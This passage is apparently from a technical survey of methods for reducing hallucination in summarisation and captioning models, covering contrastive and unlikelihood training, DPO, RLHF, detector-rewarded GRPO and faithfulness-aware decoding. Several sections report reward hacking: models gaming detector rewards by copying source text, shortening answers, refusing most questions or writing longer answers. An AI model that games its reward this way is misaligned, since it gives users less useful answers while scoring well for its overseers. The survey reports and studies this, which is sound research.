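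Likelihood training only shows a model what to write. Contrastive learning also shows it what not to write. For each article, Cao and Wang (2021), in *CLIFF*, assemble a group of good summaries and a group of bad ones. The good group contains the reference and a paraphrase, which they make by translating the reference into German and back. They tested several ways of producing bad summaries:

- swapping a name for another one from the article, so that an owl found in Flintshire is found in Bettisfield
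- hiding a name or phrase and having a language model fill the gap without seeing the article
- cutting the reference off before a name and having a summariser finish it
- using the summariser's own outputs when it gave a low probability to the start of a name or number.

The last method came from a study of the model's errors. In one summary, BART assigned a probability of 0.10 to the start of "Manchester City", which was wrong, and 0.92 to "Wayne" in "Wayne Rooney", which was correct but not in the article.

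During training, the model converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents it internally. For two good summaries i and j, the contrastive loss is:

loss = −log [exp(sim(i, j)) / Σ exp(sim(i, k))], with the sum running over all the article's other summaries k, good and bad.

Here sim is the similarity of two representations, from −1 to 1. If the two good summaries have a similarity of 0.9, and each of two bad ones has a similarity of 0.5 to the first good one, the loss is 0.85. If training lowers the bad summaries' similarity to −0.5, the loss falls to 0.40. Cao and Wang add this loss to the ordinary likelihood loss, so the model still learns to write the reference summary.

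The automatic scores barely changed. With BART on XSum, QuestEval rose from 33.09 to 33.35 when the bad summaries were low-confidence outputs. Three people who compared 100 pairs of summaries saw a larger difference. On average, they judged the new summary more factual than the ordinary model's in 31% of cases and less factual in 7%. They judged it more informative in 9% and less informative in 13%. On CNN/DailyMail, they judged it more factual in 20% of cases and less factual in 2%.

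Most XSum references contain unsupported details, and paraphrases of them do too, so the model learns from the "good" group to keep some of the errors that the contrastive loss should remove. Cleaning the references first might help, but when Cao and Wang tested an existing model trained on a cleaned subset of XSum, it had a lower QuestEval score than ordinary BART (32.25) and much less overlap with the references.

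### Penalising only the wrong words

A bad summary usually has only a few wrong words, and a language model can now label them cheaply. In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) also stopped using human references, partly because readers often prefer summaries by language models. Four models with one to eight billion parameters summarised news articles and chat conversations, and GPT-4o marked the unsupported spans, producing a training set of about 112,000 summaries. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, made errors in 83% of its conversation summaries, compared with 30% for Llama 3.1 8B.

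The baseline was ordinary fine-tuning on the summaries without errors. Huang and colleagues compared it with three methods that also use the flawed ones. In the first two, p is the probability of a token that GPT-4o marked as unsupported:

- Gradient ascent adds log p to the loss, which rewards the model for making the token less likely.
- Unlikelihood training adds −log(1 − p), which has the same aim but levels off.
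- Task vector negation fine-tunes one copy of the model on clean summaries and another on flawed ones. It then adds part of the first copy's change in weights to the original model and subtracts part of the second's.

If p falls from 0.5 to 0.01, the unlikelihood penalty falls from 0.69 to 0.01, and lowering p further barely reduces it. With gradient ascent, the term falls from −0.69 to −4.6 and has no lower limit. When gradient ascent was given too much weight, the model could no longer write coherent text, but unlikelihood training still worked with 70% of the weight on the flawed summaries.

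On the conversations, a GPT-4o judge gave the 8B baseline 4.58 out of 5 for consistency. Gradient ascent raised this to 4.64, unlikelihood training to 4.75 and task vector negation to 4.76. In one conversation, Robert agrees to collect balloons for Pam and asks for the shop's address. The baseline wrote that Robert would provide the address, while the model with unlikelihood training wrote that he requested it.

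These gains are in addition to those from training on clean summaries, so the marked errors do help. But GPT-4o both labelled the training data and judged the results, and Huang and colleagues did not check its labels thoroughly. Scores from a separate detector, AlignScore, also improved, from 0.900 to between 0.918 and 0.928. Huang and colleagues did not compare these methods with training on preference pairs, which also uses good and bad outputs.

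### Choosing examples the model already understands

General chat models learn from instruction data that covers many tasks, and even a correct, well-written response can contain facts the model does not know. *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents NOVA, a method designed to leave out such examples. Before fine-tuning, the model answers each instruction several times. An example counts as familiar if the answers are similar and many of them mean the same as the target response. Choosing by familiarity alone made the model worse at following instructions, so NOVA also ranks the examples by quality and averages the two rankings.

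Si and colleagues applied this to Alpaca, a set of 52,002 instructions and responses. They tested faithfulness with questions that the model had to answer from retrieved documents, and factuality with biographies it wrote from memory.

| Training data | Faithfulness to documents | Factuality of biographies |
|---|---|---|
| All of Alpaca | 39.9 | 42.4 |
| NOVA's top 5% | 44.8 | 50.3 |
| NOVA's top 10% | 47.0 | 46.8 |
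| NOVA's top 15% | 48.4 | 45.9 |

Discarding at least 85% of the data improved both factuality and faithfulness, whereas heavy filtering on WikiBio had very different results. This is probably because a pretrained language model can already write, so it needs far fewer examples. Almost any sensible selection would have produced part of the improvement, since three other methods reached about 44 to 45 for faithfulness with 15% of the data. Factuality was highest with 5% of the data, but faithfulness kept rising up to 15%, so someone developing a summariser should not choose a dataset by its effect on factual questions.

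### Making captioners use the image

Captioning models also learn language priors from their training text, and two changes to training are meant to make them rely more on the image. In *Plausible May Not Be Faithful*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022) hid every object word in a caption and trained the model to fill the gaps using the image and the remaining words. They added this object masking to ordinary caption pre-training, fine-tuned the model on MSCOCO captions and measured CHAIRs, the percentage of captions with a hallucinated object. They also tested the model on NoCaps, which has photos of objects missing from MSCOCO.

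| Extra pre-training | MSCOCO | NoCaps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6 | 33.5 |
| Three million web captions | 10.9 | 14.5 |
| The same captions with object masking | 9.0 | 13.1 |
| Short captions of parts of images | 9.8 | 13.9 |
| The same short captions with object masking | 9.2 | 13.1 |

With the web captions, object masking reduced hallucination on MSCOCO by 17.4%. Masking 15% of words at random reduced it by only 1.7%, so it matters which words are masked. But Dai and colleagues chose the words to mask from the MSCOCO and NoCaps object lists, which CHAIR also uses. The model may have improved less on objects that aren't on those lists.

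On unfamiliar photos, more varied training data helped far more than masking did. Pre-training on web captions alone cut the hallucination rate from 33.5% to 14.5%. The short captions worked about as well, but partly because the model named 0.24 fewer objects per NoCaps caption.

Newer vision-language models learn from questions and answers about images. The usual loss covers only the answer, and a model can often guess an answer from the question without looking at the image. Zhou, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning*, also train the model to predict the question:

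loss = −log p(question | image) − log p(answer | image, question)

The model cannot predict a question such as "What colour is the bus?" well unless it has detected the bus. Zhou and colleagues exclude stock phrases, such as instructions to answer in one word, because these are unrelated to the picture. The change needs no new data and slowed training by less than 1%.

With LLaVA-1.5 7B and greedy decoding, the share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 48.6% to 46.2%, and the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated fell from 13.4% to 11.8%. POPE accuracy rose by about half a point on the popular and adversarial questions and did not change on the random ones. The largest improvement was on MMHal-Bench, which covers more kinds of error and uses GPT-4 as the judge. The hallucination rate there fell from 68% to 53%, but answers to counting questions got worse.

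To test whether the model used the image more, Zhou and colleagues measured how much the log probability of the right answer changed when random noise replaced the image. The change was 9% larger after the new training. The benefit depended on the type of training question. In a smaller model, training mostly on ordinary questions about images improved the average score on four general tests by 21%. Training mostly on requests to locate objects did not improve the average, because those requests are fixed templates with coordinates, and the image gives the model little help in predicting them.

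## Can models be trained to prefer faithful output?

Preference training uses judgments of a model's outputs instead of reference summaries, such as which of two summaries is more faithful or how highly a detector scores each one. Judging a summary is usually easier than writing a perfect one, and in several studies this training cut hallucinations by a quarter to a half. But a model may learn to score well by copying the source or writing very little, and some of the best results come from tests in which the same judge supplied the training reward and scored the final outputs.

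### Training on one preference pair

The established method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. Developers first train a reward model on preference pairs, so that it gives the preferred output a higher score. They then train the language model to write outputs that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs themselves, with this loss for each pair:

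loss = −log σ( β log [p(a | x) / p₀(a | x)] − β log [p(b | x) / p₀(b | x)] )

- x is the input, such as an article with a request to summarise it.
- a is the preferred output and b the rejected one.
- p is the probability that the model in training gives to an output.
- p₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the original model.
- β sets how strongly the training holds the model to the original. A larger β allows less change.
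- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

The formula follows from the two-stage method. For any reward r, the best model under the penalty gives each output a probability proportional to p₀ × exp(r/β). Solving this for r gives β log(p/p₀) plus a term that depends only on the input. That term is the same for both outputs, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from the other.

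In the ferry example, x is the ferry item, a is "The Craignure ferry will stop for three days for engine repairs", and b is the same sentence with "weeks" in place of "days". Suppose the original model gives "days" a probability of 0.6 after "three", and "weeks" 0.3. At the start of training, p equals p₀, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training then moves the two probabilities to 0.8 and 0.1, the first term is 0.14 and the second is −0.55, with β = 0.5 and ignoring small changes in the words that follow. The difference is 0.69, its logistic value is 0.67, and the loss falls to 0.41.

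The words before "days" have the same probability in both summaries and cancel out, so training acts almost entirely on the one wrong word. The likelihood loss, by contrast, acts mostly on words such as "The Craignure ferry", which the model already gets right. DPO also gives a pair less weight as the model learns to prefer the faithful summary. In this example, the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.33.

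However, the loss depends only on the gap between the two outputs. If the probability of "days" fell to 0.5 and that of "weeks" to 0.05, the loss would drop to 0.37, even though the correct word had become less likely and 45% of the probability was now on other words. A model can therefore learn to avoid the rejected output without becoming more likely to write the preferred one.

### Adding errors to good summaries

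The easiest way to get preference pairs is to damage good summaries, then use the originals as the preferred outputs and the damaged versions as the rejected ones. Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *TrueBrief*, do the damage in two steps. First, a program finds the names, dates and numbers in a summary, and a language model replaces them with similar but false ones, which creates intrinsic errors. A language model then paraphrases one or more sentences and adds details that the source does not mention, which creates extrinsic errors.

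The results depended on how much the summaries were damaged. For the smallest model, the faithfulness score was 0.73 without injected errors and 0.71 with intrinsic errors alone. It was 0.77 when one sentence also had extrinsic errors, but only 0.71 when at least half the sentences did. Giving the model three damaged summaries for each good one did not help either.

Lakara and colleagues compared DPO with ordinary fine-tuning on Qwen2.5 models of four sizes. The score is the share of a summary's statements that GPT-4o judges to be supported.

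| Parameters | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 3 billion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

DPO's advantage over fine-tuning disappears at three billion parameters. The advantage is uncertain even at the smallest size, because an appendix gives the first two scores as 0.74 and 0.75, and the DPO score has a standard deviation of 0.04. The larger models had little room to improve on this measure. They may also have gained little from training on mistakes they would not have made.

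### Pairs from a detector and the model's own revisions

Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, use errors that the model actually makes. The model summarises a patient's hospital stay in plain language, a detector marks suspicious spans, and the model revises them. Detection and revision repeat until the detector finds nothing more or the process reaches a fixed limit. The researchers then train the model with DPO to prefer the revision to the first draft. The trained model writes its summaries in one pass, without the detector.

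They tried two detectors. MedCat links the medical terms in the summary to those in the notes, and the other is a language model with detailed instructions for annotators. Clinicians who did not know which system had written each summary counted the errors. Two clinicians checked each one and then settled their disagreements. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Unsupported details | Contradicted facts | Total |
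|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Fine-tuning on doctors' summaries | 50 | 7 | 57 |
| Revision with MedCat, no training | 24 | 1 | 25 |
| DPO on pairs from MedCat | 7 | 8 | 15 |

Fine-tuning on the doctors' own summaries nearly doubled the errors, as we would expect given the noisy reference summaries that Hegselmann and colleagues found in the same hospital data. DPO halved the errors, and the clinicians' relevance rating rose from 3.23 to 3.90, so the model was not avoiding errors simply by leaving out useful information. GPT-5 made 36 errors with prompting alone.

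DPO reduced only the number of unsupported details. Contradictions stayed at eight, although revision with the same detector had reduced them to one. A model can learn a general habit of leaving out drugs and procedures that are absent from the notes, but to avoid contradictions it has to read each set of notes correctly, which may be harder to teach with preference pairs. The counts are small, and Seethakantha and colleagues report the DPO result only for the better detector. In smaller tests with one clinician, the same training reduced errors from 26 to 13 for Llama 3.2 3B, but only from 15 to 13 for Gemma 3 4B.

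### Human feedback on captions

For images, people can supply the corrections. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue in *RLHF-V* that ranking long descriptions is a poor way to collect preferences, because one may describe a clock correctly while the other gets the number of people right. Their annotators instead rewrote only the wrong segments of about 1,400 answers from a vision-language model called Muffin. The answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Objects made up 41% of the corrections, positions 20% and numbers 17%.

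The original and corrected answers form a pair. A variant of DPO gives the corrected words more weight by replacing the log probability of each answer with:

score = (1/N) × [Σ log p(unchanged tokens) + γ Σ log p(corrected tokens)]

Here γ is 5, and N is the number of unchanged tokens plus γ times the number of corrected ones, so that long answers gain no advantage.

On 146 images and questions, human annotators found hallucinations in 74.7% of Muffin's answers and 55.5% of the trained model's. This is a 26% reduction across all types of error, while the 34.8% reduction given in the abstract covers only objects. Half of the overall reduction came from a preliminary step, fine-tuning on an existing set of human-written questions and answers about images, which alone brought the rate to 65.1%. That step did not reduce invented objects, so the improvement there came from the preference training.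 Giving extra weight to corrected words made little difference, since ordinary DPO reached 57.5%, or about three more answers with hallucinations out of 146.

*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) applied the two-stage method to the LLaVA model. Crowd workers chose the answer with fewer hallucinations from each of 10,000 pairs, at a cost of $3,000. The reward model trained on these choices was also a version of LLaVA, so it missed many of the same things in the picture. In the second stage, LLaVA learned to exploit this by writing longer answers.

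Fact-RLHF addresses this by giving the reward model some facts about the image, such as five captions that people wrote for it. If a response mentions a bench and none of the captions do, the bench may be hallucinated. The reward also penalizes length and wrong answers to questions with known answers. The results below are for the smaller model, with GPT-4 as the judge. MMHal-Bench measures hallucination and LLaVA-Bench measures general quality.

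| Training | MMHal-Bench | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA data | 1.3 | 81.0 |
| Better instruction data | 1.8 | 86.3 |
| Better data, then ordinary RLHF | 1.8 | 93.4 |
| Better data, then Fact-RLHF | 2.1 | 94.1 |

Ordinary RLHF made the answers more appealing but no more faithful. Fact-RLHF improved both, though better instruction data raised the MMHal-Bench score more. Researchers disagree about how reliable the benchmark's judge model is. It receives only text, including a human answer and a list of objects in the image. Sun and colleagues found that its judgments matched people's 94% of the time, while Yu, Yao and colleagues considered it unreliable at finding hallucinations and used human annotators instead.

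Other methods get their preferences from different sources. FDPO, described in *Hallucination in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), uses segments that annotators label as accurate, inaccurate or analytical but do not correct. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) avoids the cost of annotators by preferring whichever of two outputs has the better CHAIR score. A better CHAIR score after this training is weak evidence of improvement beyond CHAIR's 80 object types.

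### A detector as the reward

A detector can also score each output during training. Most recent work of this kind uses an algorithm called GRPO. The model writes several outputs for the same input, the detector gives each one a reward, and the program calculates an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four summaries have rewards of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training then makes every token in the first two summaries more likely and every token in the other two less likely. Unlike DPO on a fixed set of pairs, this method responds to the mistakes the model is currently making.

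In *HARPO*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a small detector on human-marked hallucinations and used it as the reward. A response earns 1 if the detector marks nothing, and otherwise loses points in proportion to the share of text marked. This worked so well that the model's responses became short and cautious. To counter this, they added a reward for good writing. The model receives this reward only if the detector finds no hallucination, so better prose cannot offset an invented detail.

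They tested Qwen3-4B on 831 documents from Vectara's older leaderboard and on two sets of general requests.

| Training | Summaries with a hallucination | Creative writing score | Hard requests score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3% | 17.0 | 11.2 |
| Faithfulness only | 0.7% | 9.7 | 5.3 |
| Writing only | 24.3% | 43.4 | 11.5 |
| Average of both rewards | 3.7% | 28.8 | 5.6 |
| HARPO | 1.1% | 27.5 | 12.4 |

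Rewarding good writing alone more than tripled the hallucination rate. CIDEr rewards had a similar but weaker effect on some captioning models. The order of the training data also had a large effect. HARPO starts with mostly creative writing and ends with mostly summaries and questions about documents. Reversing this order led to a final hallucination rate of 9.6%, which was worse than with no training.

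Yu, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the detector that supplied the reward also measured the low hallucination rates. On human-labelled summaries, that detector caught only 61% of those with a hallucination. The trained model may still make the kinds of error that the detector misses, and nobody read its summaries to check. Each result also comes from a single training run.

Rewarding a model only for correct answers does not make the rest of its text faithful. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports that when small reasoning models answered questions about a document, GRPO with this reward increased unfaithful reasoning behind correct answers. To address this, the paper's method also rewards individual reasoning steps.

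### Copying, shortening and refusing

A common reward is the share of an answer's sentences that a detector finds supported. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, explain why it encourages copying. Let c be the share of sentences that the model copies from the source, s(copied) the share of those that the detector accepts, and s(own) the share it accepts of the sentences that the model writes itself. Then:

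reward = s(own) + c × [s(copied) − s(own)]

In one human-labelled dataset, 1.9% of sentences copied from the source were unsupported, compared with 12.2% of the others. At those rates, if the reward is the share of supported sentences, a model that copies nothing earns 0.88 on average. It can raise that to 0.98 by copying everything, without getting any better at writing its own sentences.

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer questions from retrieved passages. "Empty" sentences are those that the question alone supports, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about when it was released. The last column gives the share of expected short answers that the response contains.

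| Training | Reward | Copied text | Words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Expected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO, held close to the original model | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8% |

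Every method raised the reward but lowered the share of expected answers, so the reward was a poor guide to progress. Plain GRPO reduced the responses to 14 words, mostly copied. Penalising the copying led the model to refuse nearly two-thirds of the questions. Copying an important sentence into a short summary is not an error under the strict definition, though, and some readers would prefer it.

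The remedy that Pham and colleagues propose, Authored-Sentence Credit, scores sentences instead of whole answers. A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests:

1. Less than half of it consists of runs of five or more words from the source.
2. The question alone does not support it.
3. The passages do support it, with more credit when the detector is more confident.

Suppose the question is how long the ferry will be out of service. "The ferry from Oban to Craignure will not run for three days" fails the first test, and "The ferry will be out of service" fails the second. "Engineers need three days to mend the ship" passes all three. The program then compares each sentence with every other sentence the model wrote for that question, so an empty sentence gets no credit for appearing in a good answer.

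Across four models and five datasets, this training reduced the error rate of the models' own sentences by a median of 38%, according to a judge not used in training. The models also wrote 46% more supported sentences of their own. Human annotators found a smaller improvement for one model on one dataset, where the share of unsupported sentences fell from 33.2% to 24.8%. In 75 pairs of answers, they preferred the trained model's answer 22 times and the original model's 12 times. The main drawback is that the trained models refused less often even when the passages did not contain the answer. A sentence correctly stating that the answer is missing earns no credit.

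Other rewards guard against omission directly. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) combines a reward for length with one for matching topics, which penalises both missing and irrelevant topics. A topic reward like this could discourage a summariser from leaving things out to avoid errors, but it doesn't measure whether the sentences about each topic are true to the source.

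### Do models learn faithfulness or style?

If preferred outputs differ from rejected ones in length, tone or vocabulary, a model can lower its loss by imitating those features. Yu, Yao and colleagues give this as a reason to correct individual segments, since the rest of the pair stays the same. With 200 corrected answers, their model hallucinated about as little as one trained on roughly ten times as many ranked pairs. Lakara and colleagues make the same argument for controlled errors. They got lower scores with heavily paraphrased summaries, which is consistent with this argument. However, the result comes from one very small model, and heavy paraphrasing changes the errors as well as the style.

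Pham and colleagues tested the role of copying more directly. Ordinary DPO raised the share of copied text from 38.8% to 53.4%. When they trained only on pairs in which both answers copied about equally, the share still rose to 44.9%. Matching the pairs removed more than half of the increase, but training the model to prefer better-supported answers still made it copy more of the source's wording.

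Another test is whether a captioner relies less on its language prior after training. Yu, Yao and colleagues measured how often models invent common objects, first across all images and then in scenes where those objects are typical, such as a bottle in a kitchen. In the typical scenes, the rate rose by 1.7 percentage points for the RLHF-V model and 9.2 points for LLaVA-1.5. They conclude that their training teaches a model not to over-generalise. But the RLHF-V model's rate across all images was much lower, and in proportion both rates rose by about 43%. The training therefore seems more likely to have made the model cautious in general than to have weakened its prior.

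### Does the training transfer?

A model that has learned to check its input should also do better on tasks it was not trained for. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* with 10,000 synthetic questions, each with a passage and an answer of a few words. Some passages contradict well-known facts, so the model has to follow the text instead of its memory. A program can check a short answer by matching it to the correct one, without a detector.

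With plain GRPO, the model learned to copy short spans from the passage even when a task called for full sentences. GPT-4o's rating of its longer texts fell from 64.3 to 23.5. The full method, CANOE, therefore has the model write a long answer and then a short one. The model is rewarded for the long answer if it can work out the correct short answer from it without seeing the passage. CANOE raised the rating to 79.7.

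The table compares CANOE with two earlier methods that use preference pairs: Context-DPO, trained on short answers, and SCOPE, trained here on XSum summaries. It shows the percentage of Qwen2.5-7B outputs in which the MiniCheck detector found no unsupported statement. None of the methods used MiniCheck as a reward.

| Training | News summaries (XSum) | Simplified text | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
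| None | 63.4 | 57.8 | 61.2 |
| Context-DPO | 60.2 | 53.4 | 62.8 |
| SCOPE | 68.3 | 72.0 | 63.2 |
| CANOE | 72.4 | 86.1 | 65.2 |

Context-DPO made summaries and simplified texts slightly less faithful, so faithfulness in short answers does not necessarily carry over to these tasks. SCOPE helped on tasks other than summarisation, but its accuracy on questions about passages with altered facts fell from 61% to 48%. CANOE improved results on all of these tasks, although its training data included no summaries.

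Authored-Sentence Credit also transferred to new datasets, reducing errors by a median of 38% on the three that Pham and colleagues had kept out of training, compared with 32% on the two used in training. All five involve answering questions from passages, so this is a narrower test than CANOE's. Seethakantha and colleagues did not test their clinical models on other kinds of text. *The Dawn After the Dark* (2024), an older study of factual questions, found that RLHF reduced false answers clearly in biomedicine but only slightly in science.

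Corrections seem to transfer less well between models. When Yu, Yao and colleagues trained LLaVA on corrections to Muffin's answers, the number of hallucinations fell by 14%, and the share of answers containing at least one hallucination fell by only 6%. Developers who switch to a new base model may therefore need to collect new pairs from its outputs, which is much cheaper with a detector than with human annotators.

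## How can decoding be steered towards supported content?

Developers can also change how words are chosen from the model's probabilities without changing the model itself. Ordinary beam search ranks partial outputs by probability alone. Steering methods add a second score, such as a measure of how much several models disagree or a detector's estimate of how well the text matches the input. The extra score helps only if it contains information that the model's probabilities lack.

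### Penalising uncertainty

Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, start from the idea that a model is more likely to hallucinate when its probability is spread over many words. They measure this spread, the predictive uncertainty, by the entropy of the next-token probabilities:

H = − Σ p(v) log p(v), with the sum running over all tokens v.

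If "Monday" has a probability of 1, the entropy is 0. In the earlier ferry example, where the three days had probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the entropy is 0.83.

Entropy can be high because several words would do equally well, or because the model has not learned which word is right. To separate the two, Xiao and Wang train five versions of the same model and compare their predictions:

epistemic uncertainty = entropy of the averaged probabilities − average entropy of the individual models

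The subtracted part is called aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose three models each give each of three days a probability of one third. The averaged probabilities have an entropy of 1.10, and so does each model, so the epistemic uncertainty is 0. Now suppose each model gives 0.98 to a different day and 0.01 to the other two. The averaged probabilities and their entropy are unchanged, but each model's entropy is only 0.11. The epistemic uncertainty is therefore 0.99, almost all of the total.

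Xiao and Wang found that four captioning models were more likely to hallucinate objects when the entropy of their predictions was high. The same was true of verbs, which they checked by hand. For their transformer model, 3% of the verbs with an entropy of up to 0.8 were wrong, compared with 44% of those above 4. One caption mentioned a cake, with an entropy of 5.29, where the photo had candles in the background that looked like cakes. Hallucination correlated at 0.27 to 0.36 with epistemic uncertainty and at 0.13 to 0.30 with aleatoric uncertainty, so both are weak guides to whether a particular word is wrong.

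The pattern also held for ToTTo, a dataset in which models write a sentence from selected cells of a Wikipedia table. Human raters found 99% of the least uncertain sentences faithful, but only 41% of the most uncertain ones. In addition, fewer than half of the most uncertain sentences were fluent.

Uncertainty-aware beam search subtracts a penalty from the usual score of each partial output y:

score = log p(y | x) − λ u(y | x)

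Here u is the output's total uncertainty and λ is the penalty weight. Suppose candidate A has a log probability of −4.0 and an uncertainty of 3.0, while candidate B has −4.3 and 1.0. Ordinary beam search ranks A higher. With λ = 0.2, A scores −4.0 − 0.6 = −4.6 and B scores −4.3 − 0.2 = −4.5, so B ranks higher. The experiments used much larger weights, from 10 to 80 for epistemic uncertainty, because its values are small.

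These results are for one captioning model with a penalty on epistemic uncertainty. An example of a generic caption is "there is no image here to provide a caption for".

| Penalty weight | Objects mentioned | Hallucinated objects | Generic captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,328 | 5.5% | 0% |
| 20 | 7,078 | 4.9% | 0.2% |
| 40 | 6,912 | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 80 | 6,493 | 3.6% | 4.6% |

At the largest weight, the captions contained about 170 fewer hallucinated objects but also about 670 fewer correct ones, or roughly four correct mentions lost for each error avoided. In all four models, CIDEr fell as the weight rose. Penalising aleatoric uncertainty was worse. At its largest weight, 28% of captions were generic and the hallucination rate was still 4.1%.

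On ToTTo, the penalty hurt results more than it helped. BLEU measures word overlap with the reference, and the other columns come from human ratings of 100 sentences per setting.

| Penalty weight | BLEU | Fluent | Faithful | Covers less than the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.1 | 92% | 79% | 34% |
| 10 | 33.6 | 83% | 84% | 41% |
| 20 | 27.4 | 73% | 80% | 52% |

The rise from 79 to 84 faithful sentences out of 100 could easily be chance, but the loss of fluency is too large to dismiss. The fall in BLEU is probably a real loss too. A lower overlap score can be harmless when the references contain unsupported details, but annotators had edited the ToTTo references to match the tables.

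The method can also miss hallucinations because, as Xiao and Wang acknowledge, a model can hallucinate with high confidence. If all five models have learned from the same captions that people sit at dining tables, they will agree on a table that isn't there. Running five models also takes a lot of compute. Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*, call this prohibitive for models of today's size and estimate the uncertainty from small draft models instead. They use the estimate to detect hallucinations, but using it to guide beam search would still need testing.

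### Reranking and lookahead

A detector, unlike an uncertainty measure, compares the generated text with the input. *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses detectors in two ways. Reranking picks the summary with the best faithfulness score from ten that beam search has completed. Lookahead applies a faithfulness score during generation, so it can reach summaries that ordinary beam search would have discarded early.

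For each likely next token, lookahead completes the summary with greedy decoding and scores the completed version:

score = log p(summary so far | x) + w × h(completed summary, x)

Here h is the faithfulness score and w its weight. Suppose the ferry summary has reached "three", and the model gives "weeks" a probability of 0.5 (logarithm −0.69) and "days" 0.4 (logarithm −0.92). If the completed summaries have faithfulness scores of 0.90 and 0.93 and w is 10, the totals are 8.31 for "weeks" and 8.38 for "days", so the decoder picks "days". Each summary is completed before it is scored because detectors work poorly on fragments. When Wan and colleagues scored only the words written so far, faithfulness hardly improved.

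Crowd workers rated BART's summaries of 200 articles from each dataset. A method's informativeness score is the percentage of times workers chose its summary as the most informative of five, minus the percentage of times they chose it as the least informative.

| Decoding | Faithful, XSum | Faithful, CNN/DailyMail | Informativeness, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.0% | 92.5% | 3.0 |
| Nucleus sampling | 32.0% | 81.5% | −20.5 |
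| Beam search | 43.5% | 98.0% | 1.8 |
| Beam search with reranking | 49.5% | 98.5% | 1.0 |
| Beam search with lookahead | 56.5% | 98.5% | 17.7 |

Sampling was clearly the worst choice, which matters because chat models often use it by default. On CNN/DailyMail, beam search left almost nothing to improve. On XSum, the gain of six percentage points from reranking could be partly chance with 200 articles, but the gain of 13 from lookahead is more convincing. Workers also found the lookahead summaries the most informative, although they agreed only weakly about this.

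The automatic scores rank the methods differently from human readers, who preferred lookahead to reranking. FactCC, an older trained detector, rated 23.0% of the XSum summaries from beam search as consistent, 23.4% with lookahead and 40.1% after reranking. Reranking scored higher because FactCC was one of the four detectors used to choose the reranked summaries, whereas lookahead used a measure of similarity to the article.

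Greedy decoding took 0.39 seconds per summary, reranking 0.77 and lookahead 3.00. To avoid this delay, Wan and colleagues trained a new model on the summaries produced by lookahead. With greedy decoding, the new model took 0.49 seconds per summary and kept a little over half of the improvement as measured by another detector. Developers lose the advantage of leaving the model unchanged, but they need to run the slow search only once, to create the training data.

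### Lookahead for sounds

The same procedure works with other kinds of input if some model can compare them with text. Sridhar, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Parameter Efficient Audio Captioning with Faithful Guidance Using Audio-Text Shared Latent Representation*, apply it to descriptions of short recordings. Their comparison comes from models such as CLAP, which convert sounds and sentences into lists of numbers so that a recording and a matching description end up close together. At each step, the program completes the partial captions greedily, measures their similarity to the recording, and combines this with the captioning model's probability:

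weighted score = (1 − α) × probability + α × similarity

With α at 0.8, similarity has much more influence than probability. The table shows results with HTSAT-BERT, the better of two comparison models. Hallucination is measured by how similar the caption is to human captions, so a higher score is better.

| Captioning model and dataset | Similarity, before and after | CIDEr, before and after |
|---|---|---|
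| Small model, AudioCaps | 0.821 → 0.862 | 0.610 → 0.659 |
| Small model, Clotho | 0.740 → 0.800 | 0.375 → 0.419 |
| HTSAT-BART, AudioCaps | 0.885 → 0.886 | 0.790 → 0.723 |
| HTSAT-BART, Clotho | 0.818 → 0.815 | 0.479 → 0.446 |

The small model improved on both measures, but the much larger HTSAT-BART did not become more faithful and its CIDEr fell. Sridhar and colleagues explain that HTSAT-BART had already been trained on WavCaps, a far larger collection of recordings, so the comparison model had nothing to add. The comparison model had also been trained on WavCaps, so it in effect gave the small captioner information from data that the captioner had not been trained on.

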